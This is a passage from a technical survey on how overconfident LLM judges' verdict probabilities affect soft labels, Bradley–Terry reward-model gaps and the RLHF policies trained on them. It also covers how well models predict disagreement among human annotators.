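Models often give their verdict tokens near-certain probabilities even when they answer without reasoning first. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo 187 questions about causation and 250 about whether an argument is logically valid. They told the models to answer directly, without explanation, and recorded the probability of the answer word ("yes", "no", "valid" or "invalid").

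Pawitan and Holmes found that the median probability of the models' answers was above 0.995 in three of the four combinations of model and task, and 0.93 in the fourth, GPT-4o on the logic questions. Accuracy was only 62 to 70 percent. More probable answers were right more often, but accuracy stayed well below the probability except where the probability exceeded 0.99999. When asked for a confidence score instead, both models gave 100 out of 100 on every logic question.

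*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found the same overconfidence on 490 response pairs, whereas the questions in the study above weren't comparisons of responses. The prompt asked for only "A" or "B". Landesberg grouped the verdicts by the probability of "A" and compared the probabilities in each group with how often A was the better response according to the dataset's reference scores.

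| Probability of "A" | Average in the group | Share of pairs where A was better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

Most verdicts fell into the top and bottom groups. To match the win rates, a soft label of 0.98 for A should have been about 0.61, and one of 0.03 about 0.31. The three middle groups are hard to interpret because they contain few pairs. When the prompt asked for a probability, the stated probabilities were closer to the win rates, with an average gap of 0.12 instead of 0.27.

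Models can also be nearly certain of two contradictory judgments. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had models judge which of two documents was more relevant to a search query, in both orders. For 24 to 45 percent of pairs, the model's preference reversed when the order changed. In about 75 percent of those reversals, its confidence was above 0.95 both times. Confidence was also barely higher for right answers than for wrong ones. On one test collection, a Gemma model's confidence averaged 0.979 when it was right and 0.964 when it was wrong.

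A developer who drops the chain of thought therefore can't count on getting a usable soft label, especially from a post-trained model.

### Fourteen labelers on hard pairs

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured confidence in all three ways on JudgeBench, a benchmark of 350 pairs on knowledge, reasoning, math and coding. Each pair has one correct response and one subtly wrong one. For the vote share, they ran each labeler ten times and took the majority verdict. They read token probabilities from the final verdict. For the stated percentage, they asked the labeler for a score from 0 to 100 alongside its verdict.

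The prompts ask for the verdict before the explanation, so ordinary chat models answered at once, while reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini reasoned before writing the verdict. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for some of the 14 labelers. The paper lists token-probability results for only eight.

| Labeler | Reasons first | Accuracy, majority of ten | ECE, vote share | ECE, token probability |
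|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 85.4% | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 76.0% | 0.185 | Not listed |
| R1-Distill-Llama | Yes | 71.7% | 0.151 | Not listed |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 63.1% | 0.349 | 0.345 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 50.6% | 0.479 | 0.508 |
| GPT-4o | No | 49.7% | 0.471 | 0.451 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 42.9% | 0.543 | 0.535 |

The reasoning models were much better calibrated. DeepSeek-R1's calibration error is close to the smallest the test can detect, because even a perfectly calibrated labeler would show an error of about 0.04 by chance on 350 pairs if its verdicts were spread evenly over five bins.

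Most of the improvement in calibration came from more accurate verdicts. If a labeler is overconfident in every bin, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, the average vote share was about 98 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and about 93 percent for DeepSeek-R1, while R1's accuracy was 35 points higher. On questions with a correct answer, reasoning makes high confidence justified more often, but this may not hold for contested comparisons.

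Vote share and token probability gave nearly the same calibration error for GPT-4.1 because it wrote its verdict before its explanation. With no text sampled before the verdict, the vote share across repeated runs mostly reproduces the token probability. GPT-4.1's ten runs must have agreed almost every time, yet more than a third of its majority verdicts were wrong, which points to a consistent bias.

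DeepSeek-R1's token probabilities are harder to explain. Its accuracy in that test was 78.3 percent and its calibration error 0.068, so its average token probability can't have been above about 85 percent, far from the saturation that Qi and colleagues report. Tian and colleagues describe these probabilities only as those of the final output tokens, which doesn't account for the difference.

Two problems also limit how far the paper's individual figures can be trusted. Its tables for the stated percentages attach the same scores to different models, though this hardly affects the two best labelers by that measure, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, because both had a calibration error of about 0.12. More seriously, several labelers did worse than chance, which Tian and colleagues don't explain. Mistral-Nemo was right on only about 20 percent of two-way choices. Confidence in a two-way choice can't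 fall below 50 percent, so a labeler with 20 percent accuracy would have a calibration error of at least 0.30 even if it always gave 50 percent. Overconfidence alone therefore can't explain some of the largest errors in the study.

### Reasoning models in 2026

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) gives a more favorable picture of stated probabilities. The study compared JEV, a commercial service that returns label probabilities without generating text, with 16 other labelers. It asked the language models for a verdict and a probability for each option, with no written rationale. Most of the reasoning models ran at low effort, which limits how much they reason before answering. The test included 1,500 RewardBench pairs and 350 JudgeBench pairs.

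GPT-4.1 scored 71.7 percent on the JudgeBench pairs, about 8 points more than in the study by Tian and colleagues. This is another reason to treat that study's absolute figures with caution. The newest reasoning models did much better, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scoring 93.1 percent on JudgeBench and 92.5 percent on RewardBench.

GPT-6 gave its verdict a probability of at least 0.9 on roughly 300 of the 350 JudgeBench pairs, and 2.0 percent of those verdicts were wrong. About a third of its verdicts on the other 50 or so pairs were wrong, so its verdicts were less reliable when it gave lower probabilities.

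Li and colleagues also report the Brier score, which sums the squared error over both options and so is twice as large as the error Wang and colleagues use. GPT-6 scored 0.095 on JudgeBench. A labeler with the same accuracy, 93.1 percent, that always gave 93.1 percent as its probability would score 0.128. On RewardBench, GPT-6 scored 0.115, and the equivalent constant guess would score 0.139.

Labelers of similar accuracy differed in how often they were confidently wrong. The table gives the share of each labeler's errors in which it gave the wrong choice a probability of 0.9 or more.

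| Labeler | RewardBench accuracy | JudgeBench accuracy | Confident errors, RewardBench | Confident errors, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 93.1% | 41% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 87.4% | 53% | 68% |
| JEV | 92.5% | 78.6% | 21% | 12% |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy on RewardBench, but it gave near-certain probabilities in more than half of its errors. Gemini and GPT-6 differed in the same way when Li and colleagues reversed the order of the responses. GPT-6 changed its verdict on 23 of the 1,850 pairs, always with a probability below 0.9, whereas 52 percent of Gemini's reversals had a probability of 0.9 or above. A reward model trained on Gemini's labels would therefore get more targets that are both wrong and extreme than one trained on GPT-6's, even though Gemini was slightly more accurate on RewardBench.

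Li and colleagues didn't run the same labeler with and without reasoning, so their evidence doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. It also concerns stated probabilities, not token probabilities.

A labeler can also look overconfident because the accepted label is wrong. In a third test, on whether an answer agrees with the evidence supplied, GPT-6 made 296 apparent errors in 2,883 verdicts at a probability of 0.9 or more. A member of the research team then checked disputed items without seeing the labels or the models' answers. On a subset of 240 answers, only 4 of GPT-6's 32 apparent errors remained after the labels were corrected.

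The labelers did much worse without a reference text to check against. Li and colleagues had three of them judge 200 general responses for hallucinations this way. GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels only 56 percent of the time, though it gave its verdicts an average probability of 0.96.

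## What near-certain targets do to a reward model and its policy

A reward model turns the labeler's probability into a gap between two scores, and reinforcement learning then acts on that gap. On the painkiller question, a label of 0.99 for response B requires a gap about eleven times as large as a label of 0.6. Most of the consequences follow mathematically from the training objectives, but researchers have tested only some of them by experiment.

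### The score gap that a label calls for

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons. In the version that Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give for statisticians, each response has a hidden score, and the chance that people prefer one response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

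P(B beats A) = σ(Δ), where Δ = score of B − score of A and σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ))

A gap of zero between two responses' scores means each has an even chance of being preferred. Adding 5 to both scores leaves that chance unchanged, so comparisons can determine the gaps between scores but not their absolute level.

To fit the scores, developers minimize a cross-entropy loss. The form in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) has a separate weight for each outcome, which leaves room for soft targets. If t is the target probability that B is better, the loss on one comparison is

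loss = −t × ln σ(Δ) − (1 − t) × ln(1 − σ(Δ))

and its slope with respect to the gap is

d(loss)/dΔ = σ(Δ) − t

The slope is the reward model's current probability minus the target. Training widens the gap Δ when the model's probability is below t and narrows it when the probability is above t. The gap stops changing where σ(Δ) = t, so Δ = logit(t) = ln(t/(1 − t)). The table applies this formula to several labels.

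| Target for B | Best score gap | Odds of B against A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 999 |
| 1 (hard label) | No finite value | No finite value |

When the label is near 1, small changes in it have a large effect on the target reward gap between the two responses. Raising the label from 0.6 to 0.8 adds about 1 to the gap, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3.

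With a hard label, the slope is σ(Δ) − 1, which is always negative, so training never stops widening the gap. The slope shrinks quickly, though, and its size is only 0.01 at a gap of 4.60. If gradient descent moved the gap directly in small steps, reaching 6.91 would take about ten times as many steps as reaching 4.60. A label of 0.99 has almost the same effect as a hard one for most of training, because the two slopes differ by only 0.01 at every gap.

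Some developers choose an extreme target on purpose. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from Cohere, describes a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on soft labels. Its developers set the target to 0.999 for gold-standard comparisons and 0.5 for gold-standard ties, which by the formula call for gaps of 6.91 and 0. An extreme target is reasonable when developers have good grounds for near-certainty, but a saturated label alone doesn't give them those grounds.

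In an earlier experiment, *RLCD* (2023) used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model as a labeler without chain of thought. Its probabilities often favored one response only slightly, and the reward model trained on them had very weak preferences, so the researchers also tried rounding the labels to 0 or 1. A 30-billion-parameter labeler gave labels much closer to 0 or 1 without rounding.

### One sampled verdict per pair

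The slope σ(Δ) − t is linear in the target t, so the average slope over several targets equals the slope at their average. Suppose again that 60 percent of the labeler's chains favor B and each chain ends at 0.99 or 0.01. A developer who samples one chain gets a slope of σ(Δ) − 0.99 with probability 0.6 and σ(Δ) − 0.01 with probability 0.4. The expected slope is σ(Δ) − 0.598, the same slope the developer would get by training on the marginal verdict probability.

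If the dataset contains many comparisons like this one and the reward model treats them alike, it will learn a reward gap of logit(0.598), or 0.40, even though no single label was close to 0.598. Errors in individual human votes cancel in the same way.

In one experiment with deliberately corrupted labels, random errors canceled only partly. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, after replacing some of the labels with arbitrary ones. Accuracy on RewardBench was 84.3 percent with the original labels, 75.7 percent with half of them replaced, and 53.2 percent, close to guessing, with all of them replaced. The reward model therefore recovered most of the signal even when half the labels were noise.

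Close comparisons add the same kind of noise, because a single verdict on such a pair is close to a coin toss. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a simulation in which between 10 and 80 percent of the training comparisons had a true preference probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Regret, a measure of how much worse the learned reward does than the true one, rose with the share of these comparisons.

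### Memorized pairs and settled bias

The cancellation depends on the reward model giving similar comparisons similar reward gaps. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that a reward model with fixed features is a logistic regression on the differences between two responses' features. If it has few features, it has to give similar pairs similar gaps. But developers usually train the whole language model, and a large one can fit each pair separately.

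Suppose a reward model has memorized 100 comparisons like the painkiller one, each labeled once. It gives B a gap of 4.60 on 60 of them and −4.60 on the other 40. The average gap is 0.92, more than twice the correct 0.41, and no pair has a gap close to 0.41. The errors cancel in the slope because it is linear in the label, but not in the memorized gaps, because the logit is nonlinear. If the developer had used a soft label of 0.6 for every pair, memorizing the labels would have done no harm.

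Researchers at Cohere report that reward models tend to memorize heavily, and that performance collapses on a second pass through the same data. They therefore used each of about 4 million lower-quality samples only once, then trained on about 350,000 better ones. This fits the derivation, since a model has less opportunity to memorize a pair it sees only once.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) measured memorization directly in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, using two datasets of about 58,000 and 137,000 human preference pairs. They trained the same reward model on 25 random subsets of each dataset, so that every pair was in the training data for 20 runs and absent for 5. They then compared the probability that the model gave to the human's choice when it had trained on the pair and when it had not. For most pairs, the probability was high in both cases, and pairs that the model got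 right only after training on them were rare. This is weaker memorization than in the calculation above, which fits every pair separately.

The pattern of memorization was unhelpful, however. Users had also scored the responses, and the difference between the two scores strongly predicted how well the model did on pairs it had trained on, but only weakly predicted how well it did on unseen pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues infer that the model lowers its loss by widening the gap between its rewards on easy pairs, without getting much better at judging new ones. They argue that an ideal reward model would instead memorize only difficult comparisons. Hard labels encourage the model to keep widening the gap, because the slope of the loss never reaches zero. In one of the datasets, the training objective used the size of the users' score differences, which may have contributed to the result, but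 the pattern also appeared in the other dataset.

In that first dataset, however, the reward model tended to give middling probabilities to pairs of responses to politically charged questions, whether or not it had trained on them. It therefore had not fully memorized individual people's votes on those pairs. The main experiments used a model with only 1 billion parameters, though a smaller run with a larger model led to the same conclusions. All the labels came from people, and Verhoeven and colleagues leave AI labels to future work.

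Settled bias doesn't cancel out, even in theory. For the labeler that favors B in 98 of 100 chains, the average target of 0.970 trains the reward model toward a reward gap of 3.49, whereas a 60/40 population split corresponds to a gap of 0.41.

*CHARM* (2025) trained five existing reward models of varying quality on additional preference data. Gains were minimal when the data left the models' biases uncorrected. Adjusting the data first to agree with scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers, improved results across benchmarks, most of all on chat. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) found that AI labelers give more wrong labels on harder pairs. If the labeler reasons first, those wrong labels will probably be as extreme as the right ones.

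### From the score gap to the policy

Researchers in reinforcement learning call the assistant the policy. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book with the same title as the survey, describes the reward as at best a proxy for what developers want. Pushing too hard on it makes the assistant worse, so developers also penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each prompt, the objective is to maximize

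average reward under π − β × KL(π ‖ π0)

where π is the policy, π0 is the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Setting the derivative with respect to the probability of each response to zero, with the probabilities summing to one, gives the ideal policy:

π(y) is proportional to π0(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The policy's odds of writing B rather than A are therefore the starting odds multiplied by exp(Δ/β). At β = 1, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds by 1.5, and a gap of 4.60 multiplies them by 99. The table shows how often the ideal policy would write B rather than A if the starting policy wrote each equally often.

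| Label for B | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 55% | 60% | 69% |
| 0.8 | 67% | 80% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 91% | 99% | 99.99% |

At β = 1, an assistant trained on correct soft labels would give each answer about as often as people prefer it. Trained on saturated labels, it would almost never write A, which 40 percent of people prefer. In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues describe an effect in this direction, where assistants trained on unclamped chain-of-thought labels learned to give more extreme responses.

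The ideal policy depends only on the ratio of reward to the penalty weight β, so doubling the reward scores has the same effect on it as halving β. A developer could therefore undo the effect of saturation on the painkiller question by making β about eleven times as large, which would bring the factor of 99 down to 1.5. But the same change would also reduce the factor to 1.5 on a comparison where 99 percent of people do prefer one response. The saturated labels give both comparisons the same reward gap, so no choice of β can restore the difference between them.

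These figures describe the optimum of the objective. They don't predict the result of a real training run, because developers normally stop long before the policy reaches the optimum, and the reward model may learn smaller reward gaps than its labels imply.

### Normalized and mixed rewards

Some training methods remove the scale of the reward before using it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has the policy write several responses to a prompt and compares each reward with the others in the group. As set out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), each response gets an advantage of

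(reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + a tiny constant)

and training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage. Multiplying every reward in the group by eleven leaves the advantages almost unchanged.

In a group of two responses, normalization gives advantages of 1 and −1 whether the reward gap is 0.41 (a 60/40 preference) or 4.60 (99/1). A saturated label therefore pushes the policy no harder than the correct one would, but the benefit of a soft label is also lost, because the policy moves as strongly on a 60/40 question as on a 99/1 question. In larger groups, normalization preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between responses.

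Normalization can't undo a stretch that affects some parts of the score more than others. The reward model in Constitutional AI learned from human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. Suppose its score is roughly the sum of a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score. People find response C more helpful than response D by 80 to 20, which gives C a lead of 1.39 in log-odds. They find D less harmful by 60 to 40, which gives D 0.41, so C should win by 0.98. If the AI labeler instead gives D a 0.99 probability of being less harmful, D gets 4.60 and wins by 3.21. Dividing every score by the same number would still leave D ahead.

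We would need experiments to learn how often this happens. The calculation assumes that the two qualities' contributions to the reward add up and that the reward model has reached the gaps its labels imply.

### Measured overconfidence in reward models

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) tested a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. The model scored single answers to questions in math, science, coding and other subjects, and the paper converted each score into a probability with σ. The probabilities averaged 0.90, but only 47 percent of the answers were correct.

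Part of this gap comes from how Agnihotri and Kapoor used the score. Training on comparisons doesn't fix the absolute level of a reward model's scores, so a score of 2.2 on a single answer need not mean a 90 percent chance of being correct. When they adjusted the scores with one multiplier and one shift, fitted on 100 labeled answers, the calibration error fell from 0.455 to 0.073.

The same reward model did very well on pairs of responses, the format it was trained for, after an adjustment of this kind. Its Brier score on the RM-Bench benchmark was 0.079, against 0.160 for the calibrated judge that Agnihotri and Kapoor proposed (lower is better). Because the adjustment removes any uniform stretch in the gaps, this result can't show whether the raw gaps were too wide.

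A fairer test of the raw scores uses only the differences between them. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) takes reward models' scores for four responses to each question and uses an extension of the Bradley–Terry model to convert them into each response's probability of being the best. Adding a constant to all four scores doesn't change these probabilities. Well-calibrated reward models tended to be accurate too, but not always, so a developer can't infer one from the other. The paper compares existing reward models that differ in many ways, so it can't isolate the effect of hard labels.

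Wide gaps between reward scores may also help. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) criticizes Bradley–Terry scores as unbounded and hard to interpret, but it also argues that widening the gap between good and bad responses gives reinforcement learning a clearer signal. A reward model with very weak preferences, like the one in the 7-billion-parameter experiment, may give a policy little to learn from. The goal of softer labels should therefore be gaps of the right size, which are large for clear-cut comparisons.

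### Experiments with hard and soft labels

Some of the most direct comparisons favor hard labels. They concern process reward models, which score each step of a math solution. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) labeled each step by having a model finish the solution eight times from that point. Soft labels reflected how likely the model was to reach the right answer from there, and hard labels reduced this to 0 or 1. The two did about equally well on the original data, but hard labels did substantially better after the researchers filtered out unreliable labels.

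*Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) extended the comparison to reinforcement learning, where policies trained with hard-label reward models consistently beat those trained with soft-label ones. For a Mistral policy, the lead was about 0.3 points on grade-school math and 1.9 on competition math, calculated from the reported margins.

The reason is probably what the labels measure. A step in a math proof is either correct or not, so its true label is 0 or 1. A model that continues from a correct step can still make a mistake later, which gives the correct step a soft label below 1. The 2025 comparison gives this explanation and adds that eight attempts provide only a crude estimate. On the painkiller question, the true label is 0.6, so rounding it introduces an error instead of removing one. The math results are therefore evidence against noisy soft labels on questions with a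 correct answer, but they don't settle whether soft labels are better for contested comparisons.

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge pairs of responses and state a probability. One version learned from soft labels, based on 5,000 prompts with ten human annotations each. It beat the untrained model on agreement with people and on calibration, but did worse than versions trained on a larger set of single binary labels. Single votes average out to the right probability, so a wider range of examples can help more than a more precise label for each. By the same logic, a developer who can generate ten chains of reasoning might do better to label ten pairs once than one pair ten times, as long as the reward model doesn't memorize them. The experiment is only indirect evidence about reward models, though, because it trained a judge by reinforcement learning.

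In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), which studied noisy human data, soft labels reduced how much a reward model learned from incorrect and ambiguous preferences, and performance on normal pairs improved. However, the reward model did not get better at telling similar responses apart. Researchers have also designed losses for soft labels, and reward models for populations with divided preferences. For example, the ensembles in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) are designed to reproduce the share of people who prefer each response.

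Dropping doubtful pairs can also improve the final policy. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) sorted preference pairs into robust, non-robust and ambiguous ones. The policy did better when its reward model was trained on only the robust pairs than when it was trained on the full dataset. This fits the view that forced verdicts on ambiguous pairs do harm, but the full dataset also contained pairs with plainly wrong labels, so the ambiguous pairs may not be the main cause.

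### Training a policy on calibrated rewards

A reward can also itself be a probability, such as a judge's estimate that an answer is correct. *SWE-RM* (2025), on reward models for software-engineering agents, argues that calibration matters directly in this case, because if 70 percent of the attempts with a reward of 0.7 succeed, training on the reward adds no systematic bias to the expected update. Miscalibration enters the update as a multiplier and distorts it.

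Calibration alone doesn't make the policy update unbiased. If 30 percent of attempts succeed, a reward model that gives every attempt a reward of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated, but the policy would learn nothing from it, though it would learn a great deal from the true outcomes. The update is unbiased only if the reward matches each attempt's chance of success, or if attempts with the same reward don't differ in any way that affects the update.

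Agnihotri and Kapoor tested the effect on a policy. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on math problems for 100 steps and varied only the reward between runs. Two of the rewards came from judges built on the same 27-billion-parameter model. One judge used the probabilities the model gave each answer option as the next token. The other used a component trained to make decisions, which the researchers' company had developed. The researchers calibrated both judges the same way on 1,024 labeled answers. They used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the size of the reward could affect training.

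| Reward | Calibration error during training | Accuracy on 500 test problems |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 72.2% |
| Random | – | 72.8% |
| Judge, next-token probability | 0.141 | 75.5% |
| Judge, decision component | 0.074 | 76.8% |
| Correct answers | – | 76.9% |

The better-calibrated judge had about half the calibration error of the other, but its 1.3-point lead in accuracy could easily be chance (p = 0.16), and each reward had only one training run. Agnihotri and Kapoor don't claim that either judge trains a better policy, and they point out that in 57 percent of the groups, the policy's eight answers were all right or all wrong, so ranking them better could rarely help. The less calibrated judge also wasn't overconfident, since its rewards were too low on average.

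The judge did prove overconfident when they trained only on problems that the policy mostly got wrong. It gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17 percent were. Its reward, which in this run also included partial credit for correct steps, averaged 0.73 for right answers and 0.41 for wrong ones, whereas an answer key gives 1 and 0. Accuracy reached 74.1 percent, compared with 75.3 percent with the answer key, a difference that could again be due to chance. So when the reward is a probability instead of a Bradley–Terry score, overconfidence in wrong answers can shrink the difference in reward that the policy learns from.

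An assistant's overconfidence is also weak evidence of saturated labels. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that the structure of reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one makes models overconfident, even though the rewards are accurate. To attribute overconfidence to the labels, an experiment would have to give two reward models the same comparisons and the same labeler's reasoning, with saturated labels for one and averaged labels for the other, and train a policy on each. None of the experiments described here did this.

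## Comparisons on which people or principles disagree

Most tests of a labeler's confidence compare its verdicts with an accepted answer. The painkiller question has none, because 60 percent of people prefer response B and the other 40 percent aren't wrong. A good label for such a pair is the share of people who prefer each response, here 0.6 for B. If the labeler works from written principles, the label could instead be the share of applicable principles that favor B.

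### Overconfident without being wrong

Suppose a labeler judges 100 comparisons like the painkiller one and always gives the more popular response a probability of 0.99. If the answer key records the majority's choice, all 100 verdicts are right and the calibration error is only 0.01. If the key instead records the choice of one randomly drawn person per pair, about 40 of the same verdicts don't match it and the calibration error is about 0.39. On contested comparisons, "overconfident" means the label is more extreme than the split among people, and a more accurate labeler can have the same fault.

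Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, use a similar 60/40 example to explain why their results don't contradict those of Yoon and colleagues. Reasoning can improve a model's calibration on questions with correct answers and still leave it bad at predicting how people's judgments split.

The share also depends on whom the developer asks. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared expert and crowd judgments of the same response pairs in part of MultiPref, a preference dataset. The expert and crowd majorities preferred opposite responses on 9.2 percent of pairs, though both groups produced the same overall ranking of six models. But a reward model learns from individual pairs, so switching from one group to the other would reverse about one majority label in eleven.

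Some splits may not reflect firm opinions. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) asks what an aggregated label measures when several responses to a prompt are acceptable. A 60/40 vote could come from people who would be happy with either answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotators' answers express stable preferences and others express no underlying preference. When there is no underlying preference, reproducing 0.6 exactly has little value, but 0.6 is still a better target than 0.99 because it trains the reward model to give only a small difference in reward between the two responses.

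### Predicting human splits

Ni and colleagues tested how well language models predict the share of annotators who choose a given label. Their three tasks were detecting hate speech in social media posts, classifying emotions in posts, and choosing the more helpful chatbot response. They split the emotion task into positive, negative and ambiguous emotions, which made five datasets. From each dataset they took a random subset of 1,000 items and a divided subset of 200. For each item in the divided subset, at least two annotators disagreed with the majority, and the minority share was between a third and a half.

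They compared three kinds of labeler at five sizes, from 8 to 671 billion parameters:

- an RLHF model that answered at once
- the same RLHF model with a chain of thought
- a reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 family, built on the same pretrained model

DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning on problems with verifiable answers, such as math and code. The four smaller reasoning models learned by imitating its output. Ni and colleagues ran each labeler with and without solved examples in the prompt. They obtained the predicted share either by asking the model to state it or by asking ten times for the most likely human label and counting the answers. This made 60 setups. Every prompt included the annotation guidelines and told the model to consider why annotators might disagree.

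The table shows the average distance between the stated share and the true share on the divided subsets, without solved examples. Lower is better.

| Labeler | Chatbot preferences | Hate speech | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Ambiguous emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF model, answers at once | 0.272 | 0.233 | 0.294 | 0.279 | 0.223 |
| RLHF model, chain of thought | 0.202 | 0.207 | 0.237 | 0.217 | 0.193 |
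| Reasoning model | 0.240 | 0.222 | 0.260 | 0.261 | 0.246 |

The reasoning models outperformed their RLHF counterparts in only 18 percent of 50 matched comparisons on the divided subsets. Chain of thought brought the RLHF models closer to the human split in 70 percent of comparisons. Both results were statistically significant.

The 18 percent is a strict count, since the individual results give 9 wins in 50 if a reasoning model has to beat its counterpart both with and without a chain of thought. In the table, the reasoning models did better than the RLHF models that answered immediately on four of the five datasets. With solved examples in the prompt, they did better on only one of the five. Long reasoning was therefore clearly worse than ordinary chain of thought, but not clearly worse than no reasoning.

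On average, the predictions were all worse than a constant 50 percent would have been. Every true share in the divided subsets lies between a third and two thirds, so always giving 50 percent would be off by at most 0.17. Every average error in the table is larger than that.

Counting ten answers estimated the human split much less accurately than asking for the share. The stated shares were closer in 98 percent of the matched comparisons. On the divided chatbot preferences, the counts were off by roughly 0.3 to 0.47 on average, while a hard label for the majority's choice would be off by 0.33 to 0.5. This is partly because the model was asked for the most likely label. A model that estimated a 60/40 split correctly should still name the majority label all ten times. Much the same applies to a preference labeler that has to name the better response.

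Ni and colleagues also checked, on the random subsets, whether models could tell which items divide people. They correlated the predicted variance, p(1−p), with the true variance, which is highest for an even split. Without solved examples, the average correlation for hate speech was 0.36 to 0.37 for all three kinds of labeler. For chatbot preferences, it was 0.14 for RLHF models that answered at once, 0.18 when they used chain of thought, and 0.14 for reasoning models.

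Two small models that the researchers fine-tuned on human shares came within 0.11 of the true share on the divided chatbot pairs. But their correlations on the random subset were almost zero, so they had probably learned to predict a middling share for every pair.

To find out why the reasoning models did worse, Ni and colleagues read 40 cases where DeepSeek-R1 and its RLHF counterpart disagreed. In 85 percent of them, R1 assumed all annotators would apply the guidelines the same way, whereas its counterpart considered people with different backgrounds. The researchers suggest that training on objective tasks teaches a model to look for one right answer, but they didn't test this directly. Making the smaller reasoning models think longer, by replacing the marker that ends their reasoning with "Wait", rarely made a significant difference.

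These results show that reasoning does not always remove uncertainty. A model asked to predict how people will split can weigh the arguments on both sides and state a number that reflects them. If it is asked to pick a winner instead, its reasoning usually ends by naming one, and it then gives that verdict a near-certain probability.

### What the chain decides

*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured the probabilities of verdict tokens, which the experiments by Ni and colleagues did not. It tested seven reasoning models on questions that had each been answered by 100 people. In two of the three datasets, people judged whether one sentence follows from another. In the third, they chose the better of two hypotheses to explain a pair of observations, which is close to a preference comparison.

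The researchers gave each model chains of thought written by the other models to separate the effect of the chain from that of the model reading it. On one of the datasets that test whether one sentence follows from another, the chain accounted for 99 percent of the variation in accuracy. The model reading the chain accounted for 83 percent of the variation in how far the probabilities were from the way people's answers were split. The chain thus largely determined which answer the model ranked most likely, but had much less effect on how the model spread its probability over the answers.

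Chen and colleagues also cut each chain into ten parts and had the models answer after each one. In the two-option task, the chain explained 1 percent of the variation in accuracy after the first part, 42 percent after five parts, and 99 percent at the end.

Reasoning moved the probabilities closer to the human split in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, which seems to conflict with the near-certain verdicts found elsewhere. However, Chen and colleagues calculated these probabilities by dividing each option's raw score by the sum of the raw scores, whereas a language model exponentiates the scores first. If two options have scores of 20 and 15, their method gives 57 and 43 percent, but the model's own probabilities are 99.3 and 0.7 percent. The researchers repeated the analysis with the usual formula and report that their conclusions about the chain and the model still hold. The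 19 improvements don't show that a labeler's verdict probabilities would be usable as soft labels.

The length of a chain may also contain information that the verdict leaves out. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) found that models wrote longer chains on questions where people's judgments were more spread out. The rank correlation was highest for Gemini 3, at 0.50. Pooling all the models' answers brought them closer to the human distribution, though people still matched one another better.

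### Why people prefer different responses

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied disagreement in two datasets of human preferences. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and the version of HelpSteer2 they used has about 12,000 pairs with three to five each. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless all the preferences were slight or ties. By this definition, 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

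The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. The table gives the share of sampled pairs in each category. The columns add up to more than 100 percent because one disagreement can have several causes.

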